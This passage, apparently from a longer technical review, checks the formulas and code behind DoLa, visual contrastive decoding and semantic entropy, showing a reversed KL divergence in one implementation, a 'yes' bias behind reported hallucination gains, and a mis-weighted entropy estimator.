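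In the paper's tests on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, DoLa raised the score for answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA. It added at most 8 percent to the time needed to generate a token.

### What the code computes

Hugging Face publishes an implementation of DoLa as *transformers-community/dola*. In the September 2025 version, the scoring step is correct. It converts both sets of logits to log probabilities before subtracting them, so no arbitrary constant remains, and it applies the plausibility constraint as the paper describes.

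The error is in the choice of layer. Call the final layer's distribution P, the candidate layer's distribution Q and their average M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), with M in second place both times. Hugging Face's code computes P, Q and M correctly, then calls a function from PyTorch, the library in which the program is written. Leaving out details of array shapes, the first call is

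F.kl_div(log P, M)

and the second has log Q in place of log P. This looks like KL(P‖M), but PyTorch's function takes its arguments in the opposite order. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the documentation page, defines the result for each token as

target × (log target − input),

where the input is the first argument and the target is the second. With log P as the input and M as the target, this is M × (log M − log P), and summing over tokens gives KL(M‖P). The page includes a note that the order differs from the standard notation.

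The correct call is F.kl_div(log M, P). The Jensen–Shannon function in Kornia, a computer vision library, uses the same PyTorch call with the arguments in the right order.

### A measure with no upper limit

Because both KL terms in the code have M as their first distribution, they combine into one sum:

½ KL(M‖P) + ½ KL(M‖Q) = Σ M(x) log (M(x) / √(P(x) Q(x))).

This compares the ordinary average of two probabilities with their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so no term is negative. The sum is zero only when P and Q are the same, and swapping them does not change it. The code therefore computes a reasonable measure of how far apart two distributions are, but not the one in the paper, so this is a code mismatch in the sense of the first section.

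The two measures nearly agree when the distributions are close. For the pair in the first section, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.10 and the code's value is 0.12. They differ more when one distribution gives a token a tiny probability and the other does not. M(x) is always at least half of P(x), so P(x)/M(x) cannot exceed 2, and KL(P‖M) cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026), which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to train one set of predictions to match another, states the same bound. The reversed ratio M(x)/P(x) has no upper limit, because P(x) can be arbitrarily close to zero.

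Suppose P gives one token a probability of 0.999999 and another 0.000001, and Q swaps the two probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69, but the code's value is 6.2. If the small probability falls to one in a trillion, the divergence stays at 0.69 while the code's value rises to 13.1.

A little algebra shows what the code measures in such cases. Its value plus the true Jensen–Shannon divergence always equals

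¼ (KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)).

The true divergence is at most 0.69, so when the code's value is large, it makes up almost all of this total. The program then in effect ranks layers by the plain KL divergence in both directions, which can be infinite, unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### An example in which the chosen layer changes

Suppose there are three tokens and two candidate layers. The final layer and layer A both consider the third token almost impossible, while layer B gives it a probability of 0.10. (Two of the rows add to 1.000001, which makes no difference to the results.)

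| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | True divergence from the final layer | Code's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.000001 | | |
| Layer A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.000001 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| Layer B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.25 |

The paper's rule selects layer A, which ranks the two plausible tokens in the opposite order from the final layer. The code selects layer B, which largely agrees with the final layer about those two tokens. The third token contributes 0.253 of B's value of 0.255.

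The choice of layer also changes the output. The plausibility constraint removes the third token, leaving only the first two. With layer A, their ratios are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, so DoLa picks the first token. With layer B, the ratios are 1.09 and 1.14, so DoLa picks the second. The third token therefore determines which layer DoLa uses and which of the other two tokens it outputs, even though DoLa could never output the third token itself.

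The example also works with a probability much larger than one in a million. If the final layer and layer A both gave the third token 0.004, the code would still choose B, although the true divergence would be larger for A. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a confident final layer gives most of them probabilities far below 0.004. How often the error changes the chosen layer in a real model has to be measured, because the layer with the largest value in the code may often have the largest true divergence too.

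### Other differences between the paper and the code

Hugging Face's program averages the KL terms over the vocabulary instead of summing them, so it does not return the true KL divergence. The PyTorch page gives the same warning about its own averaging option. The mistake does not change which layer is chosen, because the program divides every candidate's value by the same vocabulary size. It would matter only if someone compared the values with a fixed threshold or with values from a model with a vocabulary of a different size.

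When the program processes several texts at once, it averages the divergences across them and uses one layer for all, whereas the paper chooses a layer for each text. This makes no difference with a single text, but in a larger batch the layer used for one answer depends on the other texts. The reversed formula makes this worse because one text with an extreme value can determine the layer for the whole batch. The true divergence would limit each text's contribution to any layer's total to 0.69.

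A more important question is whether the early layers' hidden states should pass through the model's final normalization. In LLaMA and similar models, this step rescales the last hidden state before it reaches the output head. The Hugging Face file skips it for the earlier hidden states, which can change the early predictions a great deal. It is not clear that this departs from the paper, whose formula also shows only the head.

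Rescaling the hidden state multiplies all of LLaMA's logits by the same factor, which acts like a temperature. If the normalized hidden state gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), logits one tenth as large give (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), and logits five times as large give (0.998, 0.002, 0.00006). The normalization step also multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own learned weight, so skipping it can also change how the tokens rank.

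Either distortion affects DoLa. If the early layer's distribution is almost uniform, every token has nearly the same amateur probability, so subtracting the log probabilities barely changes the final layer's ranking. If the distribution is too sharp, most tokens have tiny probabilities, and the reversed formula exaggerates their effect. Anyone correcting the formula should therefore test it both with and without the normalization step.

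### Scores for ready-made answers

Chuang and colleagues describe two further departures themselves, both in tests where the model scores supplied answers instead of writing its own. For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, they left out the final softmax because the results were better without it. The resulting totals are not log probabilities, for the reasons given in the previous section. The effect is large on MC2, which takes all the true and false answers into account. LLaMA-7B scored 40.6 alone, 52.2 with DoLa and the softmax, and 63.8 with DoLa and no softmax, so half of the improvement came from omitting the normalization. On MC1, which considers only the top-ranked answer, omitting it made almost no difference (31.9 against 32.2).

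DoLa also gives tokens that fail the plausibility constraint a score of −1000 instead of minus infinity, so that one such token does not ruin an answer's total. But −1000 is far below any normal log ratio. Under the procedure as described, an answer with two excluded tokens will almost always score below an answer with one, whatever the ratios of the other tokens. The contrast between layers then mainly breaks ties between answers with the same number of excluded tokens. It is worth checking how many of the test answers contain such tokens, because the benchmark's writers chose the wording and the model may assign much of it a low probability.

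### What is known about the effect on published results

The evidence for the reversed divergence is the code itself. There is no known report or correction of it, and nobody seems to have measured how much it matters. The error in Hugging Face's file doesn't prove that the paper's results contain it, because the repository for the original experiments, Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"*, has its own copy of an older version of Hugging Face's library.

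Chuang and colleagues multiplied the values in their figure of divergences by layer by 100,000, which hints that the original program at least averaged over the vocabulary. A divergence that can reach 0.69 does not need such a factor, but averaging over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens reduces the maximum to about 0.00002. This also gives a test for the reversed formula, since a true Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged and scaled this way, cannot exceed 2.2, and a larger number would have to come from something else.

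The choice of layer affects accuracy. Chuang and colleagues chose layers at random on FACTOR, a test in which the model must identify the true continuation of a passage among four. LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell from 61.1 to 53.8 percent on one part of the test and from 62.6 to 54.8 percent on the other, while DoLa raised it to 62.5 and 66.2 percent. They conclude that random choice is worse than no contrast. That is true for the three larger models, but LLaMA-7B did slightly better with random layers than with no contrast.

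Choosing the layer separately for each token was not always better than using one fixed layer. A single layer picked with a validation set beat DoLa in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR and lost in seven of eight on two reasoning tests. If the original program used the reversed formula, these results show that the reversed formula works about as well as a good fixed layer, but not whether the true divergence would work better or worse.

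The reasoning behind the method might need more revision than its accuracy figures. To support the claim that facts emerge in the later layers, Chuang and colleagues recorded which layer of LLaMA-7B differed most from the final one. It was layer 0 for 76 percent of ordinary tokens but 36 percent of tokens in names. For another 25 percent of tokens in names, it was layer 30, the last candidate. A formula with no upper limit could produce this pattern from a few very small probabilities, even if the two layers agreed on most of the likely tokens. Recomputing these percentages with the divergence's arguments in the right order would show whether the pattern holds.

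Follow-up work uses the same selection rule, though not necessarily the faulty lines. In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5, a family of models that process the whole prompt with one stack of layers and generate the answer with another. On an instruction-following test, accuracy rose by 2.5 points for the smallest model, barely changed for the second largest, and fell by more than 3 points for the other two. The researchers attribute the mixed results to unstable predictions in the middle layers.

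The published divergences for one token rise from 0.0016 at layer 2 to 0.0266 at layer 22, with no statement of whether they are sums or averages. If they are unscaled averages over FLAN-T5's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, they are up to a thousand times too large to be Jensen–Shannon divergences. If they are sums, they are small enough to be Jensen–Shannon divergences, but layer 2 would then match the final layer to within about 6 percent of the total probability. That is hard to reconcile with the published rankings, where the final layer's eighth choice ranks only 1,315th at layer 2. These numbers are a good reason to inspect the program, but they don't establish which formula it used.

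*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DoLa also works poorly on tasks in languages other than English, and traces this to early layers whose predictions are in a different language from the final layer's. Such a layer gives substantial probability to words that the final layer gives almost none, so the reversed formula can produce an enormous value for it. The true divergence would also be high, so correcting the code might not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues instead skip a set of the lowest layers, which improved reasoning accuracy in 11 languages.

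## Visual contrastive decoding: valid arithmetic and a disputed explanation

Visual contrastive decoding has no known mismatch between its released code and its printed formula, unlike DoLa, but researchers dispute whether it works for the reason its inventors gave. It is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) run the model twice for each token, once with the original image and once with a copy blurred by random noise. They reason that when the image is unclear, the model relies on what is usual in its training data. The noisy copy should therefore make hallucinated objects more likely to appear in the predictions, and subtracting those predictions from the original ones should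 remove them.

### A formula that passes the checks

The method samples the next token from

softmax((1 + α) z(x) − α z′(x)),

where z are the logits for the original image and z′ those for the noisy one. This is O'Brien and Lewis's formula with two images in place of two models, so the arbitrary constants cancel. Leng and colleagues set α to 1 and add the plausibility constraint, again with a cutoff of a tenth of the top token's probability.

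One of their examples is a photograph of a black banana. The first two rows below are their logits, and the other rows follow from those logits if only these four words are possible.

| | Black | Dark | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, original image | 16.72 | 14.45 | 12.30 | 11.27 |
| Logit, noisy image | 12.57 | 11.84 | 13.57 | 14.74 |
| Probability, original image | 0.893 | 0.092 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
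| Probability, contrastive | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.00005 | 0.000002 |

The plausibility constraint alone would already remove "green" and "yellow", the two words that the contrast is supposed to suppress.

For a yes/no question, let m be the log-odds of "yes" against "no" with the original image, and m′ the log-odds with the noisy one. The method replaces m with

m + α(m − m′).

Visual contrastive decoding adds a shift to the model's original leaning towards "yes" or "no". To reduce hallucination, the shift must favour "no" when the object is absent, or at least favour "yes" less than when the object is present. The algebra does not guarantee this.

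### Higher accuracy with more false answers

Much of the evidence for the method comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1, which combines precision and recall.

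*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested the method with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. On random questions about images from COCO, a standard photo collection, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 39.2 to 46.4 percent. On adversarial questions from another collection, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often. Its share of "yes" answers rose from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and its accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

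Because half the correct answers are "yes", these figures also determine how often the model says "yes" when the correct answer is "no". This rate equals the share of "yes" answers minus the accuracy, plus 50 percentage points. On the COCO questions it rose from 2.1 to 7.8 percent, so the method more than tripled the hallucinations that POPE is meant to count. Accuracy improved only because the model also recognized more of the objects that were present.

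The model's answers with the noisy image explain the direction of the shift. Given only that image, the model answered "yes" to 28.2 percent of the COCO questions, compared with 39.2 percent with the original image. Noise mostly hid objects rather than causing the model to hallucinate them. Subtracting the noisy-image predictions, which lean towards "no", pushes the final answer towards "yes".

Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that cannot correct hallucinations, to test whether a push towards "yes" is enough. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The table gives results for the random COCO questions, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

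| | Accuracy (%) | Share of "yes" (%) | Present objects found (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| Sham prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 77.8 | 2.6 |
| Sham output rule | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |

The sham output rule beat visual contrastive decoding in all nine COCO comparisons, which covered three models and three kinds of question. On the other two image collections, plain greedy decoding beat visual contrastive decoding in all twelve comparisons.

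A better balance between "yes" and "no" does not fully explain the gains, although Yin and colleagues attribute them to it. On random questions from A-OKVQA, the third collection, the method moved the share of "yes" closer to half, from 45.1 to 52.0 percent, but accuracy fell from 88.6 to 86.8 percent. The sham rule reached a similar share, 51.3 percent, with an accuracy of 89.0 percent. The contrast evidently changed some answers that should have been left alone, and a simple bias towards "yes" would not have changed them.

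### How much the plausibility constraint contributes

Leng and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling, which picks each answer with the probability the model assigns it. This is a weak baseline for a yes/no test. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model correctly gives "no" a probability of 91.2 percent, so sampling is wrong 8.8 percent of the time. The plausibility constraint removes "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, which eliminates the error without any contrastive step.

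With two possible answers, however, this happens only when the more likely one has a probability above 10/11 (about 91 percent); below that, the constraint does nothing. On random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6 percent with sampling, 85.4 with sampling and the constraint, and 87.1 with greedy decoding. The constraint therefore closed only about half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, which is consistent with this limit. The proportion was similar for popular and adversarial questions.

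Yin and colleagues go further, saying that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the method's gains. In the text, they put its contribution on GQA at about 2.5 percent, but their table shows 1.2 to 1.6 points. The full method gained 2.0 points on average and beat the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the constraint accounted for roughly 70 percent of the gain.

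The contrast itself can also make sampling more like greedy decoding, so the remainder need not come from correcting hallucinations. If the noisy image gives no preference between the two answers, m′ is 0, and with α = 1 the method doubles the log-odds, raising the 91.2 percent probability in the example to 99.1 percent. Comparing the method with a greedy baseline removes this advantage. Visual contrastive decoding with sampling averaged 84.9 percent over the three kinds of COCO question, while greedy decoding without contrast averaged 85.5 percent.

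### Inside the model

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues repeated the COCO test with LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). Over all 9,000 questions, greedy decoding again scored 85.5 percent. Visual contrastive decoding scored 85.0 percent and raised the share of "yes" answers by seven percentage points.

They then examined 257 questions that the model had wrongly answered "yes" and 3,453 that it had correctly answered "yes". If the contrast targeted hallucinations, it would push the first group towards "no" more than the second. Using the size of this push to tell the groups apart gave an AUROC of 0.523, barely above chance. On average, both groups shifted towards "yes", by 3.32 for hallucinated objects and 3.60 for real ones, and 96.5 percent of the hallucinated answers moved further towards "yes".

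The test could have detected a real effect. A shift built to suppress hallucinations reached an AUROC of 0.885, and the test would have detected a selective component as small as 0.15, compared with the method's typical shift of 3.64. Bendre and colleagues also applied the output head to earlier layers, as DoLa does, and trained simple classifiers on the hidden states. These methods could detect from layer 8 whether the object was present, so the model had the information it needed. The contrastive shift peaked at layer 19, but they rightly do not treat this gap as decisive, because a late shift can still carry information from earlier layers.

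Their most telling control gives every question the same shift. With the method's own average shift, 1.23, accuracy rose from 85.0 to 86.5 percent, so the differences between questions, the only part of the shift that depends on the image, had made the results worse. The best constant, 0.84, reached 86.9 percent, but they chose it using the same questions they scored it on.

For written descriptions, the constraint again helped more than the contrast. With LLaVA, 57.4 percent of sampled captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the image, compared with 57.2 percent with visual contrastive decoding, 53.4 percent with the constraint alone and 50.0 percent with greedy decoding. However, the constraint does not make long texts nearly greedy at its usual setting. On a set of open-ended questions, it raised the vocabulary overlap with greedy answers only from 0.34 to 0.41, while the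 strictest setting raised it to 0.97.

Another part of their caption analysis contains a mathematical error. They call a token "amplified" if z(x) − z′(x) is positive and "suppressed" if it is negative, and report that the contrast amplifies hallucinated objects more often than it suppresses them. But this difference includes an arbitrary constant that can change its sign. Adding 1 to every noisy logit would turn a difference of 0.5 into −0.5 without changing any probability. The yes/no analysis avoids this problem because it compares two tokens, so the constant cancels.

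### Other contrasts may do better

In the *CONCOR* benchmark, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the right quantity. They ask the model which of five objects appears in a picture and calculate z − z′ for each option. They then subtract the average for the absent objects from the value for the object that is present. A positive result means that the contrast favours the correct answer, whatever the constants.

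They compared visual contrastive decoding with three variants that produce the second set of predictions differently. ICD (instruction contrastive decoding) adds a misleading instruction. SID (self-introspective decoding) keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention, and AvisC (attentional vision calibration) keeps only those that receive unusually much. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 images:

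| | Average advantage for the real object | Questions on which it was positive (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | | 71.1 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | −0.03 | 41.6 | 69.2 |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6 | 77.5 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3 | 83.1 |

Visual contrastive decoding lowered accuracy on all four models tested with this format. SID and AvisC raised it on all four, while ICD had mixed results, with gains on two models and losses on the other two. AvisC shows why the sign of a single adjustment means little. On the questions it corrected, it raised the logits of absent objects by about 14 to 16, but it raised the real object's logit more, by 17.

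These results seem to conflict with those of Bendre and colleagues, who concluded that SID does not correct hallucinations either. The format of the questions may explain part of the conflict. In their yes/no test, SID moved answers towards "yes" by 3.11 for real objects and 1.61 for hallucinated ones, which is a general bias towards "yes" plus a useful difference of 1.5. When the options in a multiple-choice question are different objects, the general bias cancels and the difference remains.

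The gains in CONCOR still need to be compared with a greedy baseline. All its accuracies come from sampling, so a contrast that only made the model's most likely tokens more likely would also raise them. Better multiple-choice answers also did not always come with better descriptions. On AMBER, a captioning benchmark, 46.4 percent of responses contained hallucinations without contrast, and SID lowered this to 39.0 percent while AvisC raised it to 48.0.

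Chen, Li and colleagues also tested all four methods with and without the plausibility constraint. With the contrast unchanged, adding the constraint reduced hallucinated objects in captions and raised F1 on POPE for every method. This supports the narrower claim that the constraint produces part of the reported gains.

### Moving the subtraction into attention

Other researchers accept that subtracting logits causes trouble but want to keep the contrast. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, found that visual contrastive decoding made 12.8 percent of the POPE answers from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, malformed, for example by repeating foreign-language tokens endlessly. Their alternative, Attention Contrastive Decoding, drops both the logit subtraction and the plausibility constraint. It changes the attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to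 the model's next step:

new weight = (1 + α) × original weight − α × noisy weight,

with the second term left out wherever the noisy weight is not the larger of the two.

Attention weights are non-negative and add to 1, but the new weights can be negative and may not add to 1. With α = 0.2, original weights of (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) and noisy weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) give (0.72, 0.42, −0.06), which add to 1.08 and so are no longer a distribution over the input. The printed algorithm does not renormalize them. The model can still use these weights, and its final softmax returns valid token probabilities, so the method is a workable heuristic.

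When LLaVA-1.5 generated captions by sampling, 54.1 percent contained a hallucinated object. Visual contrastive decoding reduced this to 53.4 percent without the constraint and 51.8 percent with it, and the attention method reduced it to 51.0 percent. The constraint therefore accounted for most of the gain from visual contrastive decoding, even in a paper that defends contrast. Under greedy decoding, the rate was 50.5 percent with the attention method and 51.6 percent with visual contrastive decoding, but the comparison does not include greedy decoding alone.

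Chen, Sun and colleagues also argue that visual contrastive decoding damages good captions. On images where the model's own caption had no hallucinations, 8.2 percent of the objects mentioned under visual contrastive decoding were hallucinated, against 4.5 percent under their method. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but the rise from 0 to 8.2 percent can't all be attributed to visual contrastive decoding, because the images were chosen for their good captions. If those captions were sampled like the rest, a second sample without any contrast would also have contained some hallucinations.

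The attention method also shifts answers towards "yes" on POPE. On the benchmark's adversarial questions, LLaVA's recall rose from 72.7 percent with plain sampling to 87.1 percent with the attention method, while its precision fell from 83.1 to 74.8 percent. The model recognized more of the objects in the images, but it also reported more objects that weren't there.

### Why the formula could not settle the dispute

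The formula for visual contrastive decoding returns a valid distribution, and the method beats plain sampling on POPE. But at least on the models tested, higher POPE scores do not mean fewer hallucinations, and the explanation that noise brings out hallucinations for the subtraction to remove has also failed. Other contrasts may still correct real errors, so the evidence does not show that contrastive decoding cannot reduce hallucination.

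Checking the algebra could not have distinguished between these claims, because the control that adds a constant to every answer uses the same formula. Suppose the second set of predictions is a copy of the first with its log-odds of "yes" lowered by c. Then m′ = m − c, and the method returns m + αc for every question. The arithmetic is as valid as in the original method, even though this version uses no information from a second image.

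## Semantic entropy: averaging over meanings that were not sampled

The methods so far change what a model writes by comparing two sets of next-token predictions, whereas semantic entropy scores the answer without changing it. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the score because ordinary entropy treats "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as different outcomes, so it can be high even when every answer states the same fact.

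The definition of semantic entropy is sound, but the formula the 2023 paper uses to estimate it from samples is not. For some questions, the formula gives a high score when the entropy is low.

### From answers to meanings

The program draws a set of answers from the model. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough. The program then groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. It uses a smaller language model, DeBERTa-large, to test whether one answer implies another. When the researchers checked 300 answers by hand, the test was right 92.7 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

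The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

p(c) = Σ p(s), where the sum runs over the answers s in c,

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

In the paper's example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1), and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two form one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

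### Why the 2023 estimator is wrong

No program can list every answer that a model might give, so Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy from the groups that turn up:

SE ≈ −(1/K) Σ log p(c),

where the sum runs over the K distinct groups among the sampled answers. They write, "This is an unbiased estimator of the entropy", which would mean that its average over many repetitions equals the true entropy. It does not.

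Entropy is an average of −log p(c) in which each group is weighted by its probability. The formula instead weights every sampled group equally, so a group with nine answers counts no more than a group with one. Averaging over the sampled *answers* would weight the groups correctly, because a group with probability 0.9 supplies about nine in ten answers. That average would be unbiased if each p(c) were known exactly.

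Once every group has turned up, the formula gives

−(1/K) Σ log p(c) = log K + KL(U‖p),

where U is the uniform distribution, which gives each group a probability of 1/K. The proof is to write out the divergence, KL(U‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p(c), and rearrange. Since the divergence cannot be negative, the formula never gives less than log K, the maximum entropy for K groups, and it gives the true entropy only if all the groups are equally likely.

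| Probabilities of two groups | Entropy | 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.008 | 3.45 |

The third row is the Paris example. The paper's illustration uses the definition and gets 0.33, but its estimator would give 1.20.

As the split between two groups becomes more uneven, the entropy falls and the formula's value rises. The formula therefore reverses the correct ranking among questions where the program finds exactly two groups, which can change the AUROC substantially.

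Small samples partly hide the error because they usually miss rare groups. A group with probability 0.001 appears in about 1 percent of ten-answer samples. In the other 99 percent, the program finds only the common group and returns 0.001, which is close to the true entropy. When the rare group appears, the score is more than 400 times the true entropy. If the two groups instead have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, both appear in 94 percent of samples, and the average score is 0.81, compared with a true entropy of 0.56. Drawing more answers increases the error because more rare groups appear.

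The 2023 formula also magnifies mistakes in the grouping. Suppose a model is certain of its answer, but DeBERTa wrongly puts one odd wording, which has probability 0.001, into a group of its own. The entropy should be 0. The mistake raises it to only 0.008, but the 2023 formula returns 3.45.

Even with the right weights, the estimator would not be unbiased, because the program does not know p(c). It can add up only the wordings it has drawn, so the sum is usually too low and minus its logarithm too high. (Often it also adjusts each answer's probability for length, which changes the sum again.)

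### The correction and its effect

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues found the fault by inspecting the released program, and reported it in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (2024), later published at a conference as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2025). They explain in an appendix that the program gives every group equal weight, which would be correct only if it had drawn the groups according to their probabilities. The error is in the estimator, not just the code, because the paper that the program accompanies makes the same mistake.

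Anyone can sample directly from the distribution over groups by drawing an answer and noting its group, but the program does not have the exact probability of each group. The main text gives a less accurate explanation, that nobody can sample directly from this distribution.

The corrected estimator divides the estimated group probabilities by their total and uses them as weights:

SE ≈ −Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c),

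where p̂(c) is the normalized estimate for each group found. Aichberger and colleagues compared the two formulas on OPT, a family of open models, with ten answers per question. They graded answers by Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, and required a score of at least 0.5. These are the AUROCs by model size:

| | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
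| TruthfulQA, 2023 formula | 0.405 | 0.512 | 0.453 | 0.438 |
| TruthfulQA, corrected | 0.846 | 0.781 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| CoQA, 2023 formula | 0.717 | 0.739 | 0.743 | 0.745 |
| CoQA, corrected | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| TriviaQA, 2023 formula | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA, corrected | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.831 |

On CoQA and TriviaQA, the correction adds only 0.014 to 0.027, but this changes which method looks best. A competing method, SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance), gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning. The 2023 formula beats SAR in three of the twelve comparisons, and the corrected formula beats it in all twelve. On TriviaQA, the 2023 formula averages 0.806, the same as a plain entropy that ignores meaning, so grouping answers by meaning showed no benefit there until the weights were corrected.

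The correction also explains some of the success of Aichberger and colleagues' own method, which deliberately looks for answers with different meanings. On CoQA, the 2023 score averaged 0.736. With the corrected formula, their method and ordinary sampling both average 0.758, so the whole improvement on that test comes from the correction.

### The large gain on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, the 2023 formula performs below chance for three of the four models, and the correction adds between 0.27 and 0.44. The 2023 formula can reverse the ranking, which could produce a gap this large, but the correction may not account for all of it.

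Aichberger and colleagues mention that another change improved the results of every method that estimates semantic entropy. They normalized the probability outside the logarithm but not the one inside it. If Z is the total before normalization, the score becomes

−Σ p̂(c) log (Z p̂(c)) = SE − log Z,

where SE is the corrected estimate. Suppose the drawn answers fall into two groups with totals of 0.3 and 0.1. Normalizing gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. Since Z is 0.4, the extra term is 0.92 and the score is 1.48. The extra term is high when the drawn answers together have a low probability, which is a reasonable warning sign but not part of the entropy. The published results do not separate its effect from that of the correction.

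If the program finds only one group, this variant and the 2023 formula give the same score, which is the negative logarithm of that group's unnormalized total. That may be one reason the correction changes so little on CoQA and TriviaQA, where answers are short and probably fall into a single group more often.

On TruthfulQA, an answer's grade is its overlap with the closest true reference minus its overlap with the closest false one. Suppose the true reference is "The Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776" and the false one differs only in giving July 4. An answer that repeats the true reference scores 1 against it and 0.8 against the false one. Its grade is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, so it counts as wrong. An AUROC based on these grades therefore depends partly on how the benchmark's writers worded the references.

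*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a much smaller signal on the same benchmark, using an entropy formula that weights the groups correctly. With five answers per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The paper attributes this to models confidently repeating the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical, but correct weights alone do not guarantee an AUROC near 0.85 on TruthfulQA.

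### Weighting groups by probability or by count

In 2024, Farquhar, Kuhn and colleagues published a revised method in *Nature*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a summary by their Oxford research group, OATML, reports that the method beat all baselines across a range of models and datasets.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, restate its two estimators. Each first estimates the probabilities of the groups and then applies the ordinary entropy formula. The version for models that reveal their probabilities uses

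p̂(c) = (sum of p(s) over the drawn answers in c) / (sum of p(s) over all the drawn answers).

This gives each group its proper weight, so a rare group can no longer dominate the score. However, the result depends on how the program treats repeated wordings. If the model gives the same answer three times, the program should add its probability once. The answers already appear in proportion to their probabilities, so adding p(s) at every appearance counts the probability twice. As the sample grows, such an estimate tends to

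Σ p(s)² over the answers in c / Σ p(s)² over all answers.

In an example that Aichberger and colleagues use for a different purpose, four answers have probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. The first two share one meaning and the last two share another, so the true probabilities of the meanings are 0.25 and 0.75. If repeated answers are counted each time they are drawn, the estimates approach 0.10 and 0.90 as the program draws more answers, and the entropy approaches 0.33 instead of 0.56. Counting repeats in effect squares each answer's probability, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers.

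McCabe and colleagues' notation implies that repeats count, because they use the same sum over answers in the count-based formula, where repeats must count. Aichberger and colleagues also print a sum over all the draws, but in their justification they add each distinct wording only once. The code may remove repeats before adding, so these formulas are a reason to check it, not evidence of an error in the published scores. Repeats are common enough to matter. In one of Aichberger and colleagues' examples, three of five ordinary samples were the same sentence about July 4.

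The count-based version avoids this difficulty by setting p̂(c) to the share of drawn answers that fall in the group, as in the first section's example with groups of 7, 2 and 1. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works for commercial models whose probabilities are not available. The 2023 formula also becomes this version if we average over answers instead of groups and estimate p(c) from the counts.

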